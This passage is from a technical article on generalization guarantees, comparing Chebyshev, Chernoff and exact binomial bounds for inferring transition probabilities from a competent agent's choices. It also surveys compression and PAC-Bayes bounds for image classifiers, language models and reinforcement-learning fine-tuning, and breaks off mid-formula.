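Take N = 50 attempts and p = 0.3, so that the expected number of successes X is 15. For an agent with δ = 0.1, P(X ≤ k\*) and P(X ≥ k\*) must both be at least 0.474. Since P(X ≤ 14) is 0.447 and P(X ≥ 16) is 0.431, the switch point k\* must be 15, and the estimate k\*/N equals p. The Chebyshev formula allows an error of 0.068. For an agent with δ = 0.9, both probabilities must be at least 0.091, so k\* can be any integer from 11 to 19. The error is then at most 0.08, while the Chebyshev formula allows 0.205.

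The error is exactly zero partly because 0.3 happens to be a multiple of 1/50. Someone testing an agent also has to work in reverse, from an observed k\* to an unknown p. They can do what Langford does with test errors and keep every p under which the observation is likely enough. Suppose the agent switches at 15.

| Failure rate | Range of p from the Chebyshev formula | Range of p from the exact inequalities |
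|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.24 to 0.37 | 0.287 to 0.316 |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.14 to 0.52 | 0.21 to 0.40 |

For these 50 goals, no analysis of the switch point can improve on the exact inequalities, because any k\* that satisfies both is the switch point of some agent whose failure rate is at most δ on all 50 goals.

The gain is largest for weak agents. For an agent with δ = 0.99, eight attempts (a goal depth of 17), instead of more than 100, are now enough to beat the trivial guess of 1/2 for every p.

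### A logarithm in place of 1/(1−δ)

Exact sums give no formula to reason with, but a better inequality than Chebyshev's does. The Chernoff bound, which Langford derives in the tutorial, limits the probability of a binomial tail beyond k to exp(−N kl(k/N‖p)). If the tail beyond k\* must hold at least (1−δ)/(2−δ), it follows that

kl(k\*/N ‖ p) ≤ ln( (2−δ)/(1−δ) ) / N.

Langford's bound for a fixed classifier on m held-out examples has the same form, with the test error in place of k\*/N, the true error in place of p, and ln(1/η)/m on the right. The N attempts correspond to the m held-out examples, and the smallest tail that the agent's competence permits corresponds to η. The world-model bound has no counterpart of KL(Q‖P), because nobody has selected the estimate from a large class of candidates for its fit to data, and in this respect it is closer to a test-set bound than to PAC-Bayes.

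The square-root shortcut turns the inequality into |p̂ − p| ≤ √( ln((2−δ)/(1−δ)) / 2N ). This replaces the factor 1/(1−δ) with a logarithm, which is 4.6 instead of 100 at δ = 0.99, and 9.2 instead of 10,000 at δ = 0.9999. For the same guarantee, an agent with δ = 0.99 now needs about seven times as many attempts as a flawless one, rather than a hundred times as many.

The exponential bound is no improvement for competent agents. The table below shows this with limits on the error for N = 50 and p = 0.3. The limits in the middle column come from inverting kl and allowing only whole-number switch points.

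| Failure rate δ | Chebyshev formula | Exponential bound | Exact inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.205 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.648 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The exponential bound describes a binomial poorly near the middle of the distribution, where a competent agent's switch point lies. The bound is useful for understanding how the error depends on δ, but a tester with a computer should use the last column.

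### Agents that randomize

Cifuentes uses Bernstein's inequality, an exponential bound of this type, to extend the theorem to agents that choose their first move at random. Such an agent may become gradually more likely to open with "left" as k grows, instead of switching from "right" to "left" at a definite k.

Suppose the better opening succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε and the other with probability 1/2 − ε. An agent with failure rate δ must choose the better one with probability at least 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε). When ε is tiny, this bound requires nothing, since both openings are about equally good. Once ε exceeds δ/(2(1−δ)), the agent must choose the better opening more than half the time. For δ = 0.1, that means whenever the better opening succeeds with probability above 0.556.

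A tester can therefore look for the last k at which the agent is at least as likely to open with "right" as with "left". Since ε can never exceed 1/2, the argument works only for δ below 1/2. For an agent that succeeds on goals of depth 2N + 1 with such a δ, Cifuentes's Theorem 2 gives

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1−p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1−δ)/(1−2δ) ).

With N = 50, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, this bound allows an error of 0.113. Evaluating the underlying inequalities exactly reduces it to 0.02, if the estimate uses the first k after the crossover, as k\* does for a deterministic agent. For a randomizing agent, the inequalities have the same form, but the smallest permitted tail is (1−2δ)/(2(1−δ)) instead of (1−δ)/(2−δ). This makes little difference at δ = 0.1, where the tails are 0.444 and 0.474. At δ = 0.4 they are 0.167 and 0.375, and the largest possible error is 0.06 for a randomizing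 agent and 0.02 for a deterministic one.

Theorem 2 also takes the agent's probabilities for each opening as known. A tester who sees only the moves would have to estimate them by asking the agent each question many times, and the result would hold only with confidence 1 − η. Randomness helps a PAC-Bayes bound, because that bound is infinite for a single network under a continuous prior, but it weakens a world-model bound because it hides what the agent treats as more likely.

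### Choosing the test goals

Dziugaite and Roy lowered their bound by choosing Q. A tester cannot choose the agent's behaviour but can choose which goals to offer. Each answer, combined with a failure rate on that goal, yields an inequality for p that holds with certainty. The tester can choose later goals based on earlier answers without loosening these inequalities, whereas Dziugaite and Roy had to loosen their bound to tune λ.

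Better goals can help because the goals in the proof of Theorem 1 can't determine p exactly, even when the agent is flawless. The switch point is a whole number from 0 to N, so the test has N + 1 possible outcomes, while p can be anything between 0 and 1. Some range of values at least 1/(N+1) wide must therefore give the same outcome, and any single estimate for that range is off by at least half its width for some p. With N = 50, a flawless agent switches at 15 for every p between about 0.291 and 0.311. Lu and colleagues face the same limit with goals that set "exactly r successes" against "exactly r + 1", where a flawless agent's preference changes at p = (r+1)/(N+1).

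Cifuentes's Theorem 4 uses much simpler goals that, like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, have only two alternatives. The agent can aim for r successes in a row or s failures in a row, and the best achievable probabilities are p^r and (1−p)^s. Comparing their logarithms shows that a flawless agent chooses the successes when r/s is below ln(1−p)/ln p and the failures when it is above. This threshold increases with p, so locating it also locates p.

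For p = 0.3 the ratio is 0.296. With s = 50, a flawless agent chooses the successes up to r = 14 and the failures from r = 15, so the ratio lies between 14/50 and 15/50, and p lies between 0.292 and 0.302. At the same depth of 101, the goals in Theorem 1 give a range twice as wide.

To prove the (ln N)/N rate, Cifuentes fixes s = N and lets r vary. The agent must be competent up to depth 2N + 1 if it is flawless, and up to depth 6N + 1 if it is deterministic with δ below 1/2. Cifuentes suspects that the condition on δ is only a convenience of the proof. The theorem also assumes less about the agent, requiring competence only on goals with two alternatives.

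The constant in the proof is large, though. The guarantee for a flawless agent is 2 ln(N+1)/N, or 0.157 at N = 50, but the actual range for p = 0.3 is only 0.01 wide. At p = 1/2, this guarantee becomes tighter than the Chebyshev formula only beyond about 700 attempts. As with the PAC-Bayes bound, a tester gets a much tighter result by evaluating the inequalities directly than by using the formula that summarizes them.

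The logarithm in the rate comes from rare transitions. With N = 50, a flawless agent prefers to bet on 50 failures in a row over success on a single attempt whenever p is below 0.056, so its choices on these goals don't distinguish any such p from zero. With the goals in Theorem 1, this happens only for transitions with probability below 1.4%.

For common transitions, the tester can do better still by varying s as well as r. If both are at most 50, r/s takes 774 different values between 0 and 1 instead of 50. When p = 0.3, a flawless agent prefers 13 successes to 44 failures but prefers 27 failures to 8 successes. These two choices put p between 0.2996 and 0.3001. The limit of about 1/N therefore comes from particular families of goals, and a flawless agent's behaviour can reveal p far more precisely.

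### The price of sharper goals

Moderate failure rates also weaken the bound less with two-alternative goals. At p = 0.3, each additional success in the required run multiplies the run's probability by 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 may choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least 90% as probable as the other. When s = 50, this is never true for a whole number r, so the agent has to switch at r = 15, as a flawless agent would. With the goals in Theorem 1, neighbouring values of k have similar probabilities, so the same failure rate lets the switching point vary more.

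But the same steepness makes a low failure rate much harder to achieve. For example, an agent might act optimally except that its table lists p as 0.33 when the true value is 0.3. On the goals in Theorem 1 with N = 50, it switches at 16 instead of 15. It errs only at k = 15, where it picks an option with probability 0.431 over one with 0.569, so its failure rate is 0.24. On two-alternative goals with s = 50, it still prefers the successes at r = 18, where they are only 2% as likely as the 50 failures, so its failure rate is 0.98 and Theorem 4 does not apply.

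If the tester knows each of these failure rates and applies the exact inequalities, the goals in Theorem 1 place p between 0.300 and 0.343, while the supposedly sharper goals place it between 0.300 and 0.367. The goals in Theorem 1 therefore give the tighter interval for this agent, but the other goals give the tighter one for an agent with the same failure rate on both kinds of goal.

Choosing goals therefore involves a trade-off like the one Langford and Caruana found in choosing how much noise to add to the weights. More noise lowered KL(Q‖P) but raised the training error, and an intermediate amount gave the best bound. Steeper goals narrow the range of p that a given failure rate allows, but they also raise the failure rate of any agent whose model is slightly wrong. The best family of goals gives the narrowest range once both effects are counted, and it will differ from agent to agent.

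Dziugaite and Roy could optimize their bound because they could compute both the training error and KL(Q‖P) from the weights and the training data. For a world-model bound, the tester can compute how much a family of goals narrows the range for any given δ, but usually can't compute δ itself. The failure rates of 0.24 and 0.98 in the example came from the true value of p.

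## Compression: counting the bits a network uses and the bits an agent needs

The bounds of Dziugaite and Roy cover only randomized networks. A compression bound can cover a single trained network, because its prior is over networks that a file of finite length can describe. The bound gets tighter as the file that reproduces the trained network gets shorter. Counting bits can also give a minimum length for an agent's description. If competence requires an accurate model of the environment, a competent agent's description must be long enough to contain that model.

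### From the length of a file to a guarantee

Suppose that, before seeing any data, a researcher fixes a code that gives each network its own string of bits, and that no string is the beginning of another. Tosses of a fair coin would produce a particular network's string of length b with probability 2^−b. These probabilities add up to at most 1 over all networks, because a sequence of tosses can begin with only one network's string.

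For a network fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over m examples strays from its expected value. The probability that the true error exceeds the training error by more than t is at most exp(−2mt²). The researcher now divides the permitted failure probability η among the networks and gives each one a share of η × 2^−b. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − η and for every network at once,

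true error ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/η)) / 2m ).

If every string has the same length, this bound reduces to the counting bound. Giving some networks shorter strings tightens the bound for them and loosens it for the rest. In PAC-Bayes terms, the prior gives each network probability 2^−b, Q puts all its probability on the trained network, and KL(Q‖P) is at most b ln 2. The researcher can therefore invert kl, as Dziugaite and Roy did, instead of using the square root.

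The square-root term is about 0.59 × √(b/m), so it depends on the number of bits per training example, b/m. Keeping the term below ten percentage points requires fewer than 0.03 bits per example, or about 1,440 bits in total for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

The bit count excludes anything the researcher fixes before seeing the data, including the architecture, the decompression program and the random initial weights. An ordinary file needs extra bits to mark where it ends. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, suggest a flat 72 bits, which covers any file up to 2^72 bits long.

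### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2022

Early work tried to explain why trained networks can be compressed. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 until it fit every training picture. It classified 92.45% of the validation pictures correctly. When they added random noise to one layer's input, at a tenth of the input's size, the noise had less and less effect as it passed through later layers.

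Such a network should also tolerate a crude version of its weights. For each layer, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues draws random matrices of +1s and −1s in advance and stores only one number per matrix, which measures how strongly the layer's weights align with it. The errors this introduces resemble random noise, so later layers damp them too. If the compressed network has q parameters with r possible values each, and its outputs stay within γ of the original's on the training pictures, its true error is at most

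(share of training pictures the original gets wrong, or gets right by a margin of less than γ) + O( √(q log r / m) ).

This is the description-length bound with b = q log₂ r.

In the later layers, which hold most of the weights, a few percent of the parameters or less were enough. The twelfth layer, for example, needed about 23,000 instead of 2.4 million. In some early layers, the theorem required more parameters than the layer has, almost six times as many in the sixth. The resulting bound was many orders of magnitude better than earlier bounds based on the size of the weights, the closest of which was around 10^15.

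The bound was still vacuous, however. If we keep the original weights wherever that takes fewer parameters, the seven layers for which Arora and colleagues list figures need about 830,000 parameters, or 17 per training image. Even at one bit per parameter, the square-root term would be about 240%, and the figures leave out constants, logarithms and a factor for depth. The guarantee also covers only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended bounds of this type to the original network.

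Zhou and colleagues instead compressed networks with existing tools and measured the resulting size. For MNIST they used LeNet-5, a small network with 431,000 weights, deleted 98.5% of the weights and rounded the rest to 16 values, which left 8.1 KiB. The network worked almost as well with noise added to the remaining weights, so their exact values were partly redundant, and a PAC-Bayes argument let the researchers subtract the redundant bits. The effective size was 6.23 KiB, or 0.85 bits per training picture. This gave a bound of 46% on the error rate, compared with 90% for guessing among ten digits.

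On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training pictures, guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to an effective size of 350 KiB and obtained an error bound of 96.5%. This was the first nonvacuous bound for ImageNet, but it was far above the pruned network's validation error of 40%. The bound relied on a PAC-Bayes formula that, like inverting kl, remains useful when the complexity term is large. With about 35% training error and 2.4 bits per picture, the square-root formula would have given about 125%.

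By 2022, Lotfi and colleagues were training networks to be easy to describe from the start, rather than compressing finished ones. They wrote the weights as θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random initialization, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only w. They rounded the entries of w to a few values, learned along with w, and used a code that gives common values shorter strings. A longer w fits the data better but takes more bits to describe, so they could choose the length that gave the lowest bound.

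On MNIST the compressed network took 0.38 KB, about 0.05 bits per picture, and the bound on the error fell from 46% to 11.6%. The table gives their bounds for five datasets. In the fourth column, training starts from weights learned on a different dataset, which don't have to be counted because they don't depend on the new data. In the last column, part of the dataset determines the starting weights, and only the rest of the data counts towards the bound.

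| Dataset | Guessing | Random start | Start trained on another dataset | Data-dependent prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The last column is close to an ordinary test on held-out data, so its gap from the "random start" column is a fair measure of how far the pure compression bounds are from the error of a good network. For ImageNet, the gap is more than 50 points.

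Part of this gap arises because compression makes the network less accurate. One ImageNet network, compressed to 46 KB, had an error bound of 94.1%. By the kl inequality, a network of that size with that bound must misclassify roughly three quarters of its training images.

On CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, the bound was 100% at every length of w. With a short w, the network could not fit the labels, and a network that did fit them took more bits to describe than the training data.

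### Language models, from documents to tokens

Language models have many more weights than image classifiers, but also much more data. Their usual loss is the number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or piece of a word), or −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. This loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) capped the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. With 1% of the uniform distribution and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the loss on any token is at most about 22 bits.

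They trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages, and treated each document as one example. To make the model compressible, they restricted the change in each large weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices and described those matrices with a short list w, as in the image work. The bound on the loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing and 10.53 for the compressed model's measured loss on validation data.

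The bound was therefore fairly close to the measured loss, but the compressed model was poor and often wrote ungrammatical text. GPT-2 trained normally had a validation loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76. Increasing the number of weights from 124 million to 849 million hardly changed the bound, which was 12.01 for the largest model.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* counts every token as an example, so much milder compression is enough for a nonvacuous bound. Tokens in a document depend on each other, but each one is a fresh draw given the text before it. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, gives a bound of the same form with m equal to the number of tokens.

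The method works for published models without retraining. The following bounds are for Meta's LLaMA2 models, with weights rounded to 2 bits each, on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bound, bits per token | Bound on the error of the top guess |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

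The largest model fits the text best but has the worst bound. At 2 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model uses about 0.012 bits per token of data, and the 70-billion-parameter model uses ten times as many. If the loss can vary by about 20 bits, the complexity term is roughly 1.3 bits per token for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. By this rough estimate, the smaller model's loss on the text itself is about 3 bits.

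A model that only records how often each token follows another is a stronger baseline than uniform guessing. On OpenWebText, its bound is 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for a quantized GPT-2.

These bounds are narrower than the document-level ones because they limit the expected loss on a redrawn next token after a context from the dataset, and do not cover new contexts. The paper argues that predicting redrawn tokens well still requires generalization, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. It estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens, and found a correlation of 97.9% with the models' accuracy on other tasks.

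### Counting only what reinforcement learning changed

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained much tighter bounds for the last stage of training, in which a language model attempts a task and a program checks the result, for example by running code against unit tests. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. Because they fixed this model in advance, the bounds count only the bits needed to describe how training changed it.

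A bound of this type depends on the final network, not on how it was found, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with many adjustable weights. They then trained a "student" with 3,984 adjustable numbers to imitate it, and rounded each number to one of five values. Describing the student's change took from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for translating questions into database queries. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the small student directly by reinforcement learning gave bounds that were 15% worse on average.

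The model generates text at random, so its reward on a given task is random too. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used to pick each token as part of the input, which makes the text a fixed function of the task, those numbers and the weights. The usual argument then applies to both sources of chance.

Their results are lower bounds on accuracy. In all four domains, the bounds are 9 to 51 points above the starting model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. For mathematics, with 456,285 problems and 7,726 bits, the formula subtracts about 8.6 points for the description length and 2.2 more because Zhu and colleagues estimated the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems. For the database domain, with 2.5 million tasks, it subtracts about 6 points in total.

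In that domain the model can query the database over several turns before it answers, so the bound already covers a simple agent. The bound applies only to tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. It also requires the starting model to be independent of the training tasks, which would not strictly hold if the model's earlier training had included some of them.

### A lower bound on the bits in a competent agent

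Zhou and colleagues also proved that overfitting limits how far a network can be compressed. An overfitted network makes fewer errors on its training pictures than on new ones, so its errors help to tell the two apart. The network must therefore contain information about which pictures were in the training set, and describing the network takes, on average, at least as many bits as that information.

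A world-model necessity theorem implies a similar lower bound on the bits an agent needs, although Richens and colleagues do not state one. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a competent agent's behaviour determines every transition probability to within ε. If some transition probability differs by more than 2ε between two environments, no single policy can be competent in both, because one estimate cannot lie within ε of both values. A collection of M environments, any two of which differ this much in some transition probability, therefore needs M different policies. At most 2^b strings in a prefix-free binary code have length b or less, so at least one of these policies needs at least log₂M bits.

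For a rough figure, take 20 states and 5 actions, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues. Suppose each action in each state has five possible next states, known in advance, with probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. There are 1,001 ways to divide ten tenths among five outcomes, so it takes about 10 bits to specify one distribution and about 1,000 bits to specify the distributions for all 100 state-action pairs.

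The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the five actions in a state share the same five possible next states, and these connect all the states, then more than 80% of the tables qualify. Excluding the rest lowers the count by less than one bit. If the agent's description must also specify which next states are possible, the count rises to about 2,100 bits.

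Two different tables on this grid differ by at least 0.1 somewhere, so the theorem can separate them only if its error is below 0.05. Under the formula in Theorem 1, this requires N(1−δ) to exceed 100. The exact inequalities require far less. With N = 10, the expected number of successes is a whole number for every probability on the grid, and a deterministic agent with a failure rate of up to 0.37 must switch exactly at that number. So an agent this competent on goals of depth 21 already needs about 1,000 bits in almost all of these environments. With 900 bits, competent agents could exist for fewer than one environment in 10^28.

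The count is also nearly as high as it could be, because a program containing the table and a planning algorithm is a flawless agent. The program's length is about 1,000 bits plus the length of the algorithm, which is the same for every environment.

### If a competent agent is smaller than the count

If someone compressed an agent for one of these environments to 500 bits and it still seemed competent, this would not contradict the theorem, because the count covers a collection of environments, some of which are simple. In the row of five positions, for instance, each action has the same chance of working at every position. If those chances are multiples of 0.1, there are only 121 such environments, so 7 bits are enough to identify one. A small competent agent would then be evidence that its environment has a regularity that the agent's description relies on.

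The missing bits could also be in the decompression program. The count assumes that the researcher fixed this program without information about the environment. If we regard the students of Zhu and colleagues as agents, they break this assumption, because their decompression program includes the 4 billion weights of the starting model. The 7,987 bits for the database domain could hold eight of the tables above, but they are a poor measure of how much the complete agent encodes about databases.

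If the environment has no such regularity and the decompression program contains no information about the environment, the agent must fail on some goals. This is a rare way to learn something about δ without knowing the transition probabilities. A 500-bit agent in an environment chosen at random from the collection almost certainly has a failure rate above 0.37 on goals of depth 21.

An environment described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, about 10^30. If its transition probabilities were unrelated to each other, no physical computer could store the model that the theorem requires, at 10 bits per state-action pair. So an agent can be competent at every goal there only if the environment has a great deal of structure.

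The lower bound on bits also limits what a compression bound can guarantee for an agent. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 bits to be competent and gets all its training tasks right. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 10% on new tasks from the same distribution, a compression bound needs about 6,600 independent training tasks. A prior that contains information about the environment would lower this number, as pretrained weights do for image classifiers.

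### The information in a policy for one reward

An agent that pursues only one goal reveals much less about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated exactly how much. They assume that an observer starts with a uniform prior over all possible transition functions and then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward. The mutual information is the average amount by which this reduces the observer's uncertainty. For |S| states and |A| actions, it is

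|S| log₂|A| bits.

The formula holds for any reward that depends on the state and is not the same in every state, whether the agent maximizes a discounted sum, a time average or, with a minor condition, a total over a fixed number of steps. The policy must be deterministic and may depend only on the current state.

There are |A|^|S| such policies, and the proof shows that each is optimal in an equal share of environments. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state preserves volume in the space of environments and turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Policies tie only in a set of environments with zero volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/|A|^|S| of the original volume.

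For 20 states and 5 actions, the formula gives 46 bits. The full transition function has |S| × |A| × (|S|−1) = 1,900 independent real numbers, and specifying each one exactly would take infinitely many bits. Even the coarse table on a grid of 0.1 takes about 1,000 bits when the five possible next states are known, so the optimal policy provides less than 5% of that. There are only 5^20 deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, so none of them could provide more.

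For example, suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and only the first state gives a reward. In each state, the optimal policy takes the action that is more likely to lead to the first state. Learning the policy gives the observer 2 bits, one comparison of two probabilities for each state. Each of the four probabilities could still have any value between 0 and 1. As with the one-step goals of Richens and colleagues, the policy ranks the actions but doesn't determine any transition probability.

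Each reward provides at most 46 bits, so an agent would need to be optimal for at least 22 rewards before its policies could convey the 1,000 bits of the coarse table. It may need more, since policies for different rewards may largely repeat the same information. Harwood and colleagues leave near-optimal policies for future work, so their formula does not yet have a version with a failure rate δ.

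## Data-dependent priors and certificates for single transitions

A compression bound grows with the number of bits needed to describe the trained network relative to a starting point fixed in advance. Researchers can reduce this number by using part of the training data to choose a better starting point. For world-model bounds, the analogous step is to find the transitions that an agent knows well and bound the error on those alone.

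### Why a prior fixed in advance is expensive

In the PAC-Bayes bounds of Dziugaite and Roy, nearly all of the excess over the true error came from KL(Q‖P). If P and Q are normal distributions over a single weight, with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, that weight adds d²/(2σ²) to the KL. A weight that training moves by one σ from the mean of P therefore adds 0.5, and a network has hundreds of thousands of weights. To keep the total small, P must be centred close to where training will end, which is hard to predict without data.

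A PAC-Bayes bound can be vacuous even when the prior is chosen with perfect knowledge of the data distribution. For bounds that are linear in the KL, Langford and Blum (2003) showed that the best prior that ignores the training sample is the average of the posterior Q over all possible samples. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) constructs a problem with 100 training examples in which even this prior gives an expected bound above 100%.

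In their problem, each input has a few informative coordinates and many that contain only noise. A linear classifier learns in a single pass, and the example at step t changes the weights by an amount proportional to 1/t, so noise from the hundredth example enters the weights at 1% of the strength of noise from the first. The first 24 examples contribute about 98% of the noise variance in the final weights. Letting the prior depend on those 24 examples and evaluating the bound on the other 76 lowers it to about 15%.

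This is legitimate because the prior only has to be independent of the examples on which the researcher evaluates the bound. With m′ such examples, and ê′(Q) for the error of Q on them, *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) gives the bound in the form

kl(ê′(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P′) + ln(2√m′/η) ) / m′,

where P′ is the prior learned from the other examples. Training may still use all the examples to find Q. The price is the smaller m′. If the researcher spends half the data on the prior, the right-hand side shrinks only if the numerator falls by more than half.

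Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor used this method for support vector machines in 2007. Dziugaite and colleagues applied it to networks trained by gradient descent and obtained an error bound of 11% on MNIST, compared with the 46% that Zhou and colleagues had obtained with a compression bound. They also tried using extra data, which the network was not trained on, to set the prior. This made much less difference when there was enough training data.

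In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy avoided splitting the data by choosing the prior with a differentially private procedure. A procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A prior that depends so little on each example behaves almost as if it depended only on the distribution, so the researcher can use the whole dataset both to choose the prior and to evaluate the bound. According to *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017), reusing the data this way typically adds 2ε² to the right-hand side of the bound. If a network makes no training errors, keeping the resulting increase in the error bound to one percentage point requires an ε of at most about 0.07, so replacing one example may change the probability of any given prior by at most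 about 7%.

In practice, Dziugaite and Roy chose the prior with a noisy form of gradient descent that is private only in the limit of infinite training. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) points out that there was no guarantee for finite training. The argument also requires independent examples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), a survey of bounds for agents that repeatedly choose among options, notes that the argument applies only if a single fixed policy generated all the data.

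### What PAC-Bayes adds to a held-out test

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues went back to simple data splitting. They trained the prior on part of the data, trained Q by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound, and evaluated the final bound on examples that the prior had not seen. The test error was about 1% on MNIST, with a bound of 1.5%, and 14.6% on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 18%. Lotfi and colleagues list 16.7% as their best bound for CIFAR-10. With priors that used no data, the same method gave 21.7% on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight bounds on six datasets and calls the learned prior crucial.

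These bounds are close to the test error, but a simpler method also gives a close bound. A researcher could train a network on half of MNIST's 60,000 training images and count its errors on the other half. If it got 1% of those images wrong, the bound for a fixed classifier would guarantee a true error of at most 1.15% with 95% confidence.

Lotfi and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10. They applied Hoeffding's inequality to a network trained on a small part of the data, and the resulting guarantee was at least as tight as the earlier data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds. In their own data-dependent bounds, the KL term was almost zero, so the bounds were little more than a held-out test of the prior.

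Training further on the second half improves the bound only if it lowers the error by more than the KL term adds. Suppose the network trained on the first half has a 2% error rate on the remaining 30,000 pictures, which gives a held-out bound of 2.2%. If further training on those pictures lowers the error rate on them to 1.5%, the PAC-Bayes bound is below 2.2% only when KL(Q‖P′) is below about 30. The networks of Dziugaite and Roy, with a prior centered at the random starting weights, had a KL of more than 5,000.

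PAC-Bayes lets us learn from the same examples that certify the result. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this self-certified learning, and argue that it makes better use of data than setting some aside for testing. The benefit should be greatest when examples are scarce.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) studied such a case in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. They searched for an instruction that makes a language model classify online comments as hate speech or not, using only 150 to 300 labelled comments. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the instruction's text, so the KL is minus the logarithm of that probability. They can give the model another text first, which makes suitable instructions more likely. The bounds below hold with 90% confidence.

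| Text that the model reads first | KL | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| A hand-written description of the task | 17.4 | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| A text optimized on earlier instructions | 28.9 | 10.4% | 69.5% |

Only the hand-written description, which used no data, gave a bound below the 50% error of a coin toss. The optimized text came from a search for wording that makes four successful instructions from an earlier run more likely. Madras and colleagues do not report whether the comments in that run were also used to compute the 69.5% bound. If they were, that bound is not valid.

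The 46.8% bound is also looser than necessary. The instruction had an error of 13.1% on 160 comments, and inverting kl for these figures gives a bound of about 37%. A held-out test would give a tighter bound even with so little data. If Madras and colleagues had searched with 80 comments and tested the selected instruction on the other 80, an error of 13.1% would have given a bound of about 23%.

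### Probe goals for a single transition

A data-dependent prior lets a bound ignore regions of weight space that training never reaches. Theorem 1 cannot ignore goals in the same way, because a single δ must cover them all. Lu and colleagues argue that this δ must be useless for deep goals. Their Proposition 3.1, mentioned earlier, shows that a non-optimal agent without memory exceeds any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

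The proof repeats a goal. Suppose an agent achieves a goal with 90% of the best possible probability. If a new goal requires achieving the first one 22 times, with a return to the start in between, the agent's probability falls below 10% of the best possible, since 0.9^22 is about 0.098. This assumes that the agent pursues each repetition exactly as it pursues the single goal.

The proposition covers only deterministic agents without memory, and these fail for a simpler reason. A goal of depth 2 can require "left" in some state and, later, "right" in the same state. These agents always make the same move in a given state, so they never achieve such a goal. Theorem 1 also covers agents that remember their history. The proposition doesn't apply to them, although their errors will still compound if they treat every repetition alike.

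Lu and colleagues therefore define competence separately for each transition. As in the proof of Theorem 1, their probe goals involve N attempts at one transition with probability p, but they set "exactly r successes" against "exactly r + 1 successes". If X is the number of successes, the two options compare as

P(X = r+1) / P(X = r) = (N−r)/(r+1) × p/(1−p).

A flawless agent chooses r + 1 as long as this ratio is above 1, which means that p is above (r+1)/(N+1). An agent with a failure rate of δ may choose the less likely option if it is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. Each choice therefore limits p:

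- if the agent chooses r, then p ≤ (r+1) / (N+1−δ(N−r));
- if it chooses r + 1, then p ≥ (1−δ)(r+1) / (N+1−δ(r+1)).

If the agent switches to "exactly r" at r\*, the estimate of p is (r\* + ½)/(N+1). Theorem 3.2 shows that for δ below 1/2 its error satisfies

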